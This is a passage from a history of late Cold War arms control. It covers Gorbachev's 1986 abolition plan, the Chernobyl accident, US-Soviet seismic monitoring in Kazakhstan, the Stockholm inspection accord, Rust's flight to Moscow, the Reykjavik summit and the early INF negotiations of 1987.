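Akhromeyev's officers had started on the plan in the spring of 1985 and had a draft by midsummer. They told very few people and waited for a moment when their leaders might accept it. That moment seemed to come after the Geneva summit, since Gorbachev had come home knowing that Reagan also wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. At the end of December, Akhromeyev showed the plan to the defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov. Korniyenko, the deputy foreign minister who had quarrelled with Shultz in Geneva, took it to Shevardnadze. General Nikolai Chervov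 carried a copy to Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea.

The drafters' motives look much like those behind Reagan's zero option in 1981. Andrei Grachev, later Gorbachev's spokesman, wrote that they saw almost no chance that the Americans would accept, but expected to gain a strong negotiating position and some good publicity. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert, recalled Akhromeyev reasoning that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would benefit from its advantage in conventional forces. Chernyaev was impressed at first but came to regard the plan as mainly military propaganda.

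Gorbachev probably meant the plan more seriously. He thought Reagan's hopes would make it attractive to him, and in April he told visiting American congressmen that if they thought it was propaganda, they should test him by accepting it. Grachev adds that adopting a plan written by Akhromeyev and Korniyenko allowed Gorbachev to "trap" his military into supporting deep cuts. Officers who had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons could not easily object in principle to abolishing a few hundred missiles in Europe.

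Reagan took the proposal seriously too. On the day of the announcement he wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down", and in February he overruled advisers who wanted to call it a publicity stunt. Shultz warned his own arms control officials that, whatever they thought of a world without nuclear weapons, the president thought it was a very good idea. But most allied governments opposed the proposal, and the State Department and the Pentagon were fighting over the reply. Reagan's letter of 22 February dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

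The plan's drafters, then, saw it largely as propaganda, while Gorbachev saw it as a goal he did not yet know how to reach. Hotta finds that Soviet diplomacy changed little in the months after the announcement, despite the new language. That fits Reagan's complaint in May 1986 that he had seen no constructive follow-up. More convincing evidence of change came that summer, when the Soviet government began admitting foreigners to places it had always kept closed.

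### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine. Soviet authorities said nothing publicly for two days. Then workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and Moscow admitted to an accident in a statement a few sentences long. Gorbachev did not speak to the country about it until 14 May.

Secrecy had failed to hide the accident and had left Soviet leaders poorly informed about their own reactors. At a Politburo meeting in July, Gorbachev attacked the nuclear industry for shutting itself off from outside criticism. In August a Soviet delegation under the chemist Valery Legasov gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unusually frank account of the accident. The account was still incomplete, because the delegation put most of the blame on the operators and said much less about faults in the reactor's design.

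The accident also gave Soviet officials a small example of what nuclear war might do. One damaged reactor had contaminated land across several countries and required an enormous clean-up, even with roads and hospitals intact. In his May broadcast, Gorbachev connected the accident with the danger of nuclear war and extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. He later argued that even a conventional war could make Europe uninhabitable because it would wreck nuclear power stations.

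Chernobyl probably did more to weaken the case for secrecy than to create a new policy. Akhromeyev's staff had written the abolition plan before the disaster, and Gorbachev had already accepted the principle of inspection. Hotta argues that Chernobyl was not the decisive push behind the Stockholm accord. But it may have helped Gorbachev abroad. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Амрамина и Пилипенко, 2018), a Russian history of test monitoring, suggests that his appeals for a test ban sounded more sincere after the disaster.

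### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited Reagan to do the same. Reagan refused. His administration said a ban on underground tests would be impossible to verify, and accused the Soviet Union of breaking a 1974 agreement that limited tests to 150 kilotons, or ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

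Seismologists check for underground tests by recording the waves that travel through the ground. It is difficult to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes and mining blasts, and to estimate how powerful they were. Opponents of a ban also worried about "decoupling", in which a tester muffles a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavern. Theory predicted that this could weaken the signal by a factor of about 200. When American scientists tried it in a Mississippi salt mine in 1966, the signal was weakened by a factor of about 60 at low frequencies and less at high ones. High frequencies also help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. In 1979 a Norwegian station recorded a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan while waves from an earthquake were arriving, and the test stood out clearly only at high frequencies.

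This meant that sensitive, high-frequency instruments near the test sites might settle much of the argument. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed that private organisations set up their own monitoring. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, developed a similar idea and presented it at a workshop in Moscow the following May. After a weekend of consultations, Velikhov signed an agreement with the NRDC on behalf of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Under it, seismologists from each country would monitor the other's main test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the Nevada Test Site.

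The Americans reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July 1986, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), an account by three participants. They set up stations at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, in a triangle around the test site, 200 to 300 kilometres from it. The first instruments were portable and sat near the surface. In 1987 the teams replaced them with better seismometers in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less background noise. Soviet officials gave the visitors maps and geological data and let them choose where to put the stations, but would not let them onto the test site.

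Velikhov had not secured clear permission for any of this. The defence ministry complained that the stations were too close to the test site and called the project "high treason". Other officials objected that the Americans were offering nothing equivalent in Nevada. At a Politburo meeting that had begun with a tense discussion of Chernobyl, members decided that the proposal needed more study. But the Americans and their instruments were already in Kazakhstan, so Velikhov stayed behind to ask Gorbachev what to do. Gorbachev gave him no firm answer, and Velikhov took that to mean he could carry on.

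Velikhov told this story 11 years later and had an interest in showing how much depended on him. But it agrees with the Russian history, which also describes opposition from the defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons. His account suggests that the first American monitors reached the edge of a secret Soviet test site without any change in the official rules, because the general secretary chose not to stop them.

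The American government was slower to admit Soviet scientists. In November 1986 the State Department refused to let Soviet seismologists into Nevada, so they had to choose station sites using information from American colleagues. Velikhov complained to Charles Wick, the head of the US Information Agency, who carried a letter from Velikhov to Reagan. The stations around the Nevada site began working early in 1988.

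Few of the scientific results surprised specialists. The rock at Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves much better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced a signal more than twice as strong as an American one of the same power. American officials who ignored this difference had overestimated the power of Soviet tests. Later measurements, including some from joint nuclear tests in 1988, supported the conclusion that the Soviet Union had not broken the 150-kiloton limit at Semipalatinsk. The three stations could also detect explosions of around ten tons of TNT, a tiny fraction of the power of a normal nuclear test.

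Soviet scientists could have made part of this case years earlier if their government had let them. Amramina and Pilipenko write that Soviet censors cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals before the journals reached libraries, even articles that defended the Soviet Union.

The political effect mattered more than the seismology. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues, who were campaigning for a test ban at the time, think the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on that vote. The Senate did not agree to halt testing until six years later. Reagan did not join Gorbachev's moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

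Velikhov continued to use visits to make his case. In 1987 he took an American group that included three members of the House to a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The US government said the radar violated the ABM Treaty because it was deep inside the country. The visitors concluded that the radar was unsuitable for directing missile interceptors and was probably meant to warn of an attack, but its location still broke the treaty. Shevardnadze admitted the violation two years later.

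### The Stockholm accord

Soviet officials could present the seismic project as private cooperation between scientists, but at the Stockholm talks the government itself had to decide whether to let officers from NATO armies into the country.

The conference had opened in January 1984 with 35 countries: every European state except Albania, plus the United States and Canada. For the first year and a half, the two sides argued over its purpose. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred declarations, such as promises not to use force. NATO governments wanted advance notice of military exercises and a way to verify it. The 1975 Helsinki agreement had asked countries to give notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, but governments had followed it unevenly and nobody could inspect the exercises.

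The change came at the end of August 1986, when Akhromeyev travelled to Stockholm and said that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection. He was the first serving chief of the Soviet General Staff to visit a Western country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*.

Hotta describes a quiet struggle in which Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm overcame opposition from the KGB and the military, including the General Staff. Having the chief of the General Staff announce the concession in public would have made it difficult for his officers to keep fighting it.

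Soviet leaders also had a practical reason to settle. They wanted a later conference on disarmament in Europe, and an American delegate believed they knew it depended on an agreement in Stockholm. On 19 September, the day the Stockholm conference was supposed to end, Shultz and Shevardnadze were due to meet in Washington to discuss another summit.

Three weeks of bargaining followed over the details:

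| Issue | Soviet position | NATO position | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a country must accept each year | 2 | 5 | 3, with no more than 1 from the same country |
| Aircraft for inspections | Soviet | Neutral | Chosen jointly by the two countries |
| Size of exercise that observers may attend | 18,000 troops | 6,000 troops | 17,000 troops |

The argument over aircraft mattered because NATO officials feared that a host country might supply a faulty plane to prevent an inspection, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. NATO gave up much more than the Soviet side did on the number of troops, but its military advisers did not think the compromise would much affect how the agreement worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. The compromise required governments to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300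 tanks. They could not hold one with more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed it the year before.

The *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), adopted by the 35-country CSCE, set strict time limits for inspections. A government that suspected a violation had to give a reason for its request, but the other side could not delay the inspection by disputing it. The host had to answer within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. They could bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones.

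The inspection rules had important limits. Inspectors had no right to enter military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft, and the host could close other sensitive places. The rules applied in Europe only as far east as the Ural Mountains, so they did not cover Soviet Asia. They were politically binding but lacked the legal force of a treaty. An inspector could find out whether a division was really on a training exercise, but could not open a shed to look for an SS-20. Even so, the Soviet government had now accepted that foreign officers could come at short notice and that disliking their reasons was not grounds for refusing them.

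The rules took effect on 1 January 1987. At the end of August an American team carried out the first inspection, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. By then negotiators in Geneva were already working on much more intrusive rules for the INF Treaty, so the visit did not cause that change, but it gave both armies some practice. Other governments also carried out inspections. In August 1988 four West German officers spent three days inspecting Soviet and East German troops in East Germany.

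### Rust's flight

On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, an 18-year-old West German amateur pilot, took off from Helsinki in a small rented Cessna and flew to Moscow. Soviet radar operators spotted him near the coast, and a fighter pilot got close enough to see what he was flying. No one gave the order to fire. Commanders had become more cautious about civilian aircraft since 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. Air-defence staff farther inland confused the Cessna with Soviet light aircraft. Rust landed beside Red Square in the early evening.

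Gorbachev was in East Berlin at a Warsaw Pact meeting. Two days later the Politburo dismissed Marshal Alexander Koldunov, the commander of the air defences, and Sokolov lost his post as defence minister. Many other officers were punished, although accounts differ widely on the number. Gorbachev passed over more senior generals to replace Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, whom Savranskaya and Blanton describe as more loyal and less ambitious.

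In February, Sokolov had backed separating the INF talks from SDI. But in April, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze offered to give up the SS-23, a new missile that Soviet officials said was too short-range for the treaty to cover. Sokolov called this a "state crime". Rust's flight gave Gorbachev a reason to remove Sokolov that was unrelated to arms control and that few officers could dispute in public.

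Gorbachev had made the concession six weeks before the flight, so the flight did not cause it. The military's resistance also continued afterwards. Akhromeyev, who had also opposed giving up the SS-23, kept his job, and officers on the negotiating team went on objecting into the autumn. But once Yazov took over the ministry, they no longer had a defence minister willing to lead them.

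## The Reykjavik summit of October 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986. By the second evening, each had said he was willing to abolish all nuclear weapons within ten years. They went home without an agreement because Gorbachev would not accept any cuts unless the United States kept its work on SDI in the laboratory. But they had already settled the main terms for removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

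### What each side expected

Gorbachev thought of the meeting while on holiday in Crimea in August, when the Geneva negotiations were making no progress. On 15 September he wrote to Reagan proposing "a quick one-on-one meeting" and complained that the two governments had not begun to carry out what they had agreed in Geneva. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that Reagan underlined that complaint on his copy.

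American officials expected little from Reykjavik. Shultz told Reagan that the meeting would prepare for a later summit in the United States. In its briefing book, the State Department assumed that the best achievable result was a ceiling on ballistic missile warheads somewhere between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400.

Gorbachev was planning something much larger. Akhromeyev, Korniyenko and a third official had drafted cautious instructions, which he rejected after Chernyaev told him that they would not stun Reagan. He warned the Politburo that without bold proposals the country would be drawn into an arms race "beyond our strength". Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* includes four of the Soviet planning papers. Under the last of them, the Politburo's negotiating position, Gorbachev would first propose that the United States drop the issue of missiles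 in Asia. If that failed, he could offer to negotiate about them separately, and as a last resort he could offer to keep 100 warheads there and let the United States have 100 on its own territory.

Another of the papers, signed by the defence minister and the head of the KGB, among others, recommended telling the Americans that the two sides could settle medium-range missiles separately from space weapons and strategic arms. The final position did not include that sentence. If Gorbachev had used it, the summit would probably have ended differently.

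### Saturday: halving the strategic arsenals

The leaders began alone, with interpreters and notetakers, at 10:40 on Saturday morning. According to the American record published by the Office of the Historian, Gorbachev set out his proposals after the foreign ministers joined them. The two countries would halve their strategic arms, including the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried the Americans. They would remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and the Soviet Union would drop its demand to count British and French weapons, which had helped deadlock the talks of 1981–1983. They would freeze missiles with ranges under 1,000 kilometres and then negotiate about them. Gorbachev hoped to leave the SS-20s in Asia for later.

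In return he wanted both sides to promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to confine research and testing on space weapons to laboratories. He also wanted talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. He said he would accept any necessary verification, including on-site inspection.

Reagan answered that afternoon, largely by reading from a paper. He accepted the 50% cut and suggested ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. He was less bold about Europe. He offered to let each side keep 100 intermediate-range warheads there and another 100 elsewhere, and he refused to give up the Pershing II. Gorbachev remarked that the Americans no longer seemed to like their own zero option. He asked whether Reagan would accept zero in Europe if they solved the problem of Asia, and Reagan said yes.

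Reagan also proposed a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and share the benefits of missile defence. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer to share seriously, because the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union milk factories. According to the Office of the Historian, Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought the benefits would not be shared.

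That night Nitze and Akhromeyev led teams of experts through ten hours of talks and made good progress on strategic arms. Edward Rowny, one of the Americans, recalled in an oral history for the US Army Corps of Engineers that Akhromeyev agreed to count a bomber carrying only bombs as one weapon toward the 6,000 limit, however many bombs it held. The two sides could not agree about the SS-20s in Asia.

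### Sunday morning: the 100-warhead formula

Reagan repeated his offer of 100 warheads each in Europe and 100 each elsewhere. Gorbachev dismissed interim solutions as palliatives. They argued about which side British missiles belonged to and whether Soviet crews could move the SS-20s west. Gorbachev then offered to remove every Soviet and American intermediate-range missile from Europe and to accept the American figure of 100 Soviet warheads in Asia and 100 American ones on US territory. Reagan agreed at once.

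The terms were very favourable to the United States. According to one of Holloway's papers, the Soviet Union had 1,363 warheads on medium-range missiles and the United States had 332, so the Soviet Union would have given up 1,263 and the United States 232. In Asia, the Soviet Union would have kept about a fifth of its SS-20 warheads. Soviet planners had preferred to keep 100 warheads in Europe as well, because they expected British and French forces to double within ten years.

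Gorbachev had used his last fallback position, and he asked when the Americans would start making concessions. They made none on the ABM Treaty. He then said that his proposals formed a package, and Reagan replied that they should not be linked. Gorbachev was ready to finish there. Reagan asked whether they were really going to leave with nothing, and Gorbachev said they were. They moved on to radio jamming, Soviet films and grain sales, until Shevardnadze asked whether he and Shultz were to "remain unemployed". According to the Office of the Historian, the leaders gave them the lunch break to find wording both sides could accept and arranged to meet again at three.

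### Sunday afternoon: from missiles to everything

Over lunch Shultz read Shevardnadze a new American proposal. Both sides would halve their strategic arsenals in five years and eliminate all their remaining offensive ballistic missiles in the next five. After that, either side could deploy defences. Gorbachev's counterproposal kept the same two five-year periods but would eliminate all strategic arms, including bombers.

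For a while the mood was good. Reagan imagined that in ten years he and Gorbachev would return to Iceland, each with his country's last nuclear missile, and give a tremendous party for the whole world. Reagan said he would be so old by then that Gorbachev would not recognise him. Gorbachev said he was not sure he would live that long, especially after negotiating with Reagan.

They broke for an hour, and Reagan returned with a proposal he called his final effort. Gorbachev asked why it covered strategic arms in the first five years but only ballistic missiles in the second. Reagan said he had heard during the break that the Soviets mainly cared about ballistic missiles. After some confusion, he said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied, "We can do that," and Shultz said, "Let's do it," according to the American record published by the Office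 of the Historian.

In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), a translation of the Soviet record, Gorbachev's reply is a little cooler: "We could say that, list all those weapons." But Reagan and Shultz say much the same in both versions, so the exchange certainly took place. It was very brief, nobody wrote it into either side's proposal, and the leaders did not discuss how to verify abolition or what to do about other nuclear powers. (Reagan had suggested that morning that if the two of them stood together, other countries would follow.)

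Gorbachev then returned to his demand that SDI testing be confined to the laboratory, which took up almost all of the remaining session. Reagan said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI and asked Gorbachev, as a favour, to let him keep that promise. Gorbachev answered that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but this was a matter of principle, and people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed. They parted shortly before seven. The Soviet transcript records Reagan saying at the end that he did not think Gorbachev had wanted an agreement anyway. The American notetaker left this out and recorded Gorbachev sending his regards to Nancy Reagan.

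### The final texts

The wording below follows the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation to the Nuclear* (1986), which carried the proposals to the American negotiators in Geneva ten days later. Gorbachev added the sentence in the last Soviet entry during the afternoon.

| Subject | Last Soviet text | Last American text |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty | Neither side may withdraw for ten years | Neither side may withdraw for ten years |
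| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all remaining strategic offensive arms | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| Work on defences during the ten years | No testing of space-based components in space, "except research and testing conducted in laboratories" | Research, development and testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
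| After ten years | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both sides | Either side may deploy defences unless they agree otherwise |

The third row mattered because the two arsenals were different. The Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based missiles. The United States had more modern bombers, some carrying 20 or more cruise missiles each, and its own text would have let it keep them. Reagan argued that missiles strike within minutes and can't be recalled, whereas bombers are slow and have to get past air defences. Gorbachev asked what would happen when the missiles were gone and nuclear-armed bombers were still flying. But he thought the drafters could sort this out, and once both men had said they would abolish everything, the difference hardly mattered and the remaining dispute was over SDI.

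### What "laboratory" meant

Since 1985 Reagan's officials had argued that the ABM Treaty's ban on developing and testing defences in space did not cover new technology such as lasers. The day after the summit broke down, the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* traced the breakdown to this dispute. A promise to do only what the treaty permitted could not resolve it, and Reagan acknowledged this when he suggested that negotiators in Geneva could decide what the treaty permitted. Gorbachev wanted the word "laboratory" in the text because it would settle the dispute in his favour.

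The restriction would have delayed SDI's tests more than its research. Soviet planners expected the Americans to demonstrate prototypes by 1990 and to test lasers and other weapons in space by 1995. The White House aimed to show by the early 1990s that effective defences were feasible, according to staff talking points quoted by the Office of the Historian. Confining tests to the laboratory for ten years would have ruled that out. Design work, computing and indoor tests of parts could have continued, and Gorbachev offered to allow mock-ups and prototypes. Matlock later thought that the limit would have done little harm to a programme at such an early stage. But as the Hoover Institution's account of the summit points out, Gorbachev never defined a laboratory, so Reagan could not be sure what he would be giving up.

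The Soviet papers show why Gorbachev held out for the word "laboratory". According to them, the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based defences, and ten years without American tests would help it catch up. A promise only to delay deployment would have done little for the Soviets, who did not think the Americans could build a full system in ten years anyway.

The same papers from Gorbachev's experts also make his demand look like a poor bargain, since he was refusing cuts he badly wanted in order to slow down SDI. They forecast that the system would not be fully deployed until after 2010, and they judged it impossible in practice to intercept every warhead. On Saturday Gorbachev himself told Reagan that SDI did not worry the Soviet Union militarily.

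Gorbachev had a reasonable argument. A leaky defence becomes more useful as the other side's arsenal shrinks. If 1% of warheads get through, an attack with 10,000 lands 100 of them, but an attack with 1,000 lands only ten. Gorbachev feared that the Soviet Union would spend ten years destroying its missiles while the United States tested its defence, and that the Americans would then be ready to deploy it just when he had the least to respond with. Reagan replied that by then there would be no missiles left to stop. If so, Gorbachev could fairly ask why the United States needed a defence at all. Reagan said it was like keeping a gas mask after the world had banned poison gas, in case a madman made the weapons again. According to the Soviet account, Gorbachev said he had heard about gas masks and maniacs "probably ten times already".

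Reagan's refusal is also hard to justify on the merits of the programme. Yonas (2016), SDI's first chief scientist, blames the failure partly on Gorbachev's fear of a space race and partly on Reagan's "misguided commitment" to SDI. Reagan's staff credited SDI with making the Soviets talk seriously about deep cuts. They may have been right, but at some point a government has to accept the concessions its leverage has won, and no Soviet leader had ever offered as much. Reagan and Shultz's best answer was that they would need SDI as leverage for years yet, because the Soviet Union would carry out its cuts over a decade while the limit on SDI would take effect immediately.

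Reagan and Gorbachev may have overlooked a compromise that would have allowed outdoor tests on Earth but not in space. Reagan objected that researchers eventually have to take their work outdoors. The written Soviet text prohibited testing in space, and near the end Gorbachev said he would sign in two minutes if Reagan accepted that ban. But minutes earlier he had insisted that nothing leave the laboratory, so it was unclear which restriction he meant. On 30 October the Politburo discussed a new position that would permit tests in the air and at ground sites, but not in space.

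Savranskaya and Blanton's conclusion that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula seems too strong, since the formula left open the possibility of tests in space and the new Soviet position did not. The new position does suggest that confining tests to the laboratory was less a matter of principle than Gorbachev had claimed. Holloway thinks Gorbachev probably could not go beyond the Politburo's instructions while in Iceland. In Vienna in November, Shevardnadze tried to discuss with Shultz what the ABM Treaty allowed, but Shultz declined.

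### Alarm among allies and generals

Even if Reagan had agreed to confine SDI testing to the laboratory, he would have struggled to deliver his side of the bargain. He had not consulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the allied governments about abolishing ballistic missiles within ten years, let alone all nuclear weapons.

NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in troops and tanks. Without them, West European governments would have had to pay for much larger armies or accept a greater risk of conventional war. Thatcher had a further problem because Britain was buying American Trident ballistic missiles for its own nuclear deterrent. She later wrote that hearing how far Reagan had been prepared to go felt like an earthquake beneath her feet.

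Thatcher flew to Camp David and on 15 November secured a statement that restored most of what she wanted. It gave priority to an INF agreement, a 50% cut in strategic arms and a ban on chemical weapons. It also said that NATO would continue to need nuclear deterrence, and it confirmed the sale of Trident. It did not mention abolishing ballistic missiles. Allied pressure therefore helped narrow the American agenda to the parts of Reykjavik that negotiators could realistically finish. But even those parts worried several allied governments, which feared that eliminating intermediate-range missiles in Europe would leave them facing shorter-range Soviet missiles and reopen the gap between their defence and America's that the Pershings were meant to close.

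The Reagan administration had already begun to retreat from its positions at Reykjavik. On 3 November Reagan signed a directive on how to follow up the summit. It kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but, as Savranskaya and Blanton note, left out what he and Shultz had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs quickly objected even to the smaller goal, arguing that the United States would need large increases in conventional spending to replace the missiles. Reagan then lost much of his popularity over the Iran-Contra scandal, which involved secret arms sales to Iran. The scandal also forced out his national security adviser, John Poindexter, who had been overseeing the follow-up work.

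The dispute over the word "laboratory" delayed the more modest agreements, but it probably did not prevent the abolition of nuclear weapons. Reagan could not have persuaded his own government and allies to accept abolition within ten years, and Gorbachev might have had similar trouble with his generals.

### What survived

Formally nothing did, because Gorbachev had said that without the laboratory limit they should forget everything they had discussed. In practice each side now knew what the other would accept:

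- no Soviet or American intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and 100 warheads each elsewhere;
- no counting of British and French forces;
- a freeze on shorter-range missiles, followed by negotiations;
- on-site inspection in principle;
- ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles for strategic arms, with the lenient rule for counting bombers.

The INF Treaty included the second and fourth items, and it went further than the first and third by abolishing both classes of missile everywhere. The last item became part of START in 1991.

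The agreement on inspection was the least precise. Reagan had asked for data exchanges before and after the reductions, observers at the destruction of the missiles, and monitoring of the remaining missiles and related facilities. Gorbachev did not address these requests one by one, but said that once real disarmament began, the Soviet Union would want verification "three times more" than the United States. He had accepted the principle of inspection in January, but his negotiators had not yet said which facilities they would open to inspectors.

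### Failure or breakthrough?

Many people at the time considered the summit a fiasco, and the photographs of the two leaders leaving the house seemed to confirm it. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* reports that later verdicts have ranged from "a perilous near disaster" to a "historic near miss".

If the summit failed, the package is the main reason. By Sunday lunchtime the leaders had agreed on the hardest question about intermediate-range missiles. Shultz had drafted a passage on them for a joint statement, and Gorbachev called it clear. They still had to settle details of verification and shorter-range missiles, but they could have announced the principle that day. In an early 1987 directive, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan wrote that the two sides had substantially narrowed their differences, but that the Soviets had taken "a major step backward" by tying every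 area of arms control to SDI. He had an interest in blaming the Soviets, but the transcripts confirm that they made this link.

In the package's defense, Gorbachev probably made his concessions on Europe and Asia partly because he hoped to get limits on SDI in return. But one of his own planning papers had treated the missiles as a separate question, and he kept the concessions when he finally dropped the package in February 1987.

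Gorbachev's reaction supports the view that Reykjavik was a breakthrough. On the flight home he told his aides that he was "even more of an optimist after Reykjavik". Two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook", but then described the summit as a new and higher level from which to pursue disarmament. Leaders tend to say such things after failed summits, so his conduct over the following weeks, when he tried to hold the Americans to what they had said in Iceland, is better evidence. In *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*, an official State Department history, Wilson also credits the summit with propelling both the INF and the START negotiations.

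The two readings are compatible. The package explains why there was no agreement in October 1986, and the concessions made in Reykjavik explain why the two governments could move so quickly once the package was dropped. But the concessions were not enough by themselves, since the leaders also agreed on numbers for strategic arms and START still took almost five more years. After Reykjavik, the outline of an INF agreement existed, and Gorbachev had to decide that he could sign it without getting anything on SDI.

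## Negotiating the INF Treaty in 1987

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, without waiting for cuts in strategic arms or limits on SDI. He and Reagan had worked out most of the terms at Reykjavik. The treaty they signed in December went well beyond those terms, because over the summer each government gave up missiles it had wanted to keep or had claimed the right to build.

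### Dropping the package

The negotiators in Geneva made little progress over the winter. In December the Soviet side accused the Americans of inventing new obstacles, including wanting the option to station their last 100 warheads in Alaska, within reach of Soviet territory. In January Soviet negotiators asked for a framework agreement covering INF, strategic arms and space weapons together. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they tried to put off the details until it was agreed.

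In the first week of February, a delegation from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, visited Moscow. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Union, October 1986–January 1989* lists among its members the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, and General David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Akhromeyev told them that the Soviet Union was willing to move ahead, but only on the basis of the package, and that he doubted the talks would produce anything in Reagan's last two years. The visitors answered that the package would get him nowhere and that the two sides should negotiate each subject separately. According to the National Security Archive's (2019) summary of the Soviet record, they also told him that Congress would never have ratified the abolition plans discussed at Reykjavik.

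The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently let return from internal exile, gave similar advice at an international forum in Moscow that winter. The journalist Frances FitzGerald credits his speech with ending the Soviet attachment to the package. Savranskaya and Blanton think, based on the internal documents, that the credit belongs to other people, above all Yakovlev.

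On 25 February, Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a long memorandum about the Americans' visit. He argued mainly from politics in Washington and said little about Soviet security or SDI. The right wing was strong in the Republican Party, the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and a presidential election was coming. If Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty before Reagan left office, he needed an INF agreement as soon as possible to show that he was serious. Yakovlev also wanted to move quickly because the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would look bad in Western Europe, and a large new initiative would soften the effect.

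The Politburo met the next day, as the first test took place. The notes of the session, published in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), show a rambling discussion. Gorbachev opened by saying the Geneva talks were coming to a dead end. Gromyko, who had agreed the original linkage with Shultz in January 1985, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he called it a step backwards. Yegor Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the party, was keener on the idea and thought it would not weaken the country's defences.

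Gorbachev seemed to waver. When Ligachev asked what they would lose, he replied that they needed the SS-20s to delay SDI. When Sokolov, the defence minister, brought up the British and French missiles, Gorbachev told him that there would be no war with Britain or France. He even wondered whether they could trade the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, but Dobrynin, by then a party secretary, said that would not work. Gorbachev finally returned to the damage from the nuclear test and concluded, "Therefore let's untie the package."

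The National Security Archive believes that the leaders had probably decided privately before the session. It also says that everyone present spoke in favour, but this overstates the evidence for Sokolov, whose only recorded remark is the one about Britain and France. The arguments in the notes are about SDI, European opinion and how to handle Washington. The notes don't record anyone mentioning the Geneva statement or its sentence on nuclear war, but they are too condensed to rule it out.

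### A separate treaty, with a gap in it

Gorbachev had told the Politburo that he might make the announcement in mid-March, but he made it two days after telling them. He offered to eliminate Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles in Europe within five years. The Reykjavik allowance of 100 warheads for each side outside Europe still stood.

American officials had some reason to be wary. By the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's count, this was at least the fourth time the Soviet Union had linked INF to other subjects or unlinked it. In mid-March Reagan wrote on a CIA paper, "So let's take advantage of this eagerness to put something over on us." On 4 March his negotiators had presented a draft treaty based on the Reykjavik numbers.

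The new offer left out shorter-range missiles. At Reykjavik Gorbachev had proposed to freeze them as part of an INF agreement, but now he wanted to negotiate them separately. He promised only to move the SS-12s in East Germany and Czechoslovakia back to the Soviet Union once the two sides had a treaty. The Americans objected that shorter-range missiles could hit many of the same targets as the SS-20 if they were deployed in the right places. A treaty that ignored them would have let the Soviet Union replace much of what it was destroying.

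### Shultz in Moscow

Shultz flew to Moscow in April during a row over espionage. Marine guards at the American embassy there had supposedly let Soviet agents in, and the Senate had passed a resolution urging him not to go. (The case later turned out to rest on false confessions that investigators had coerced.)

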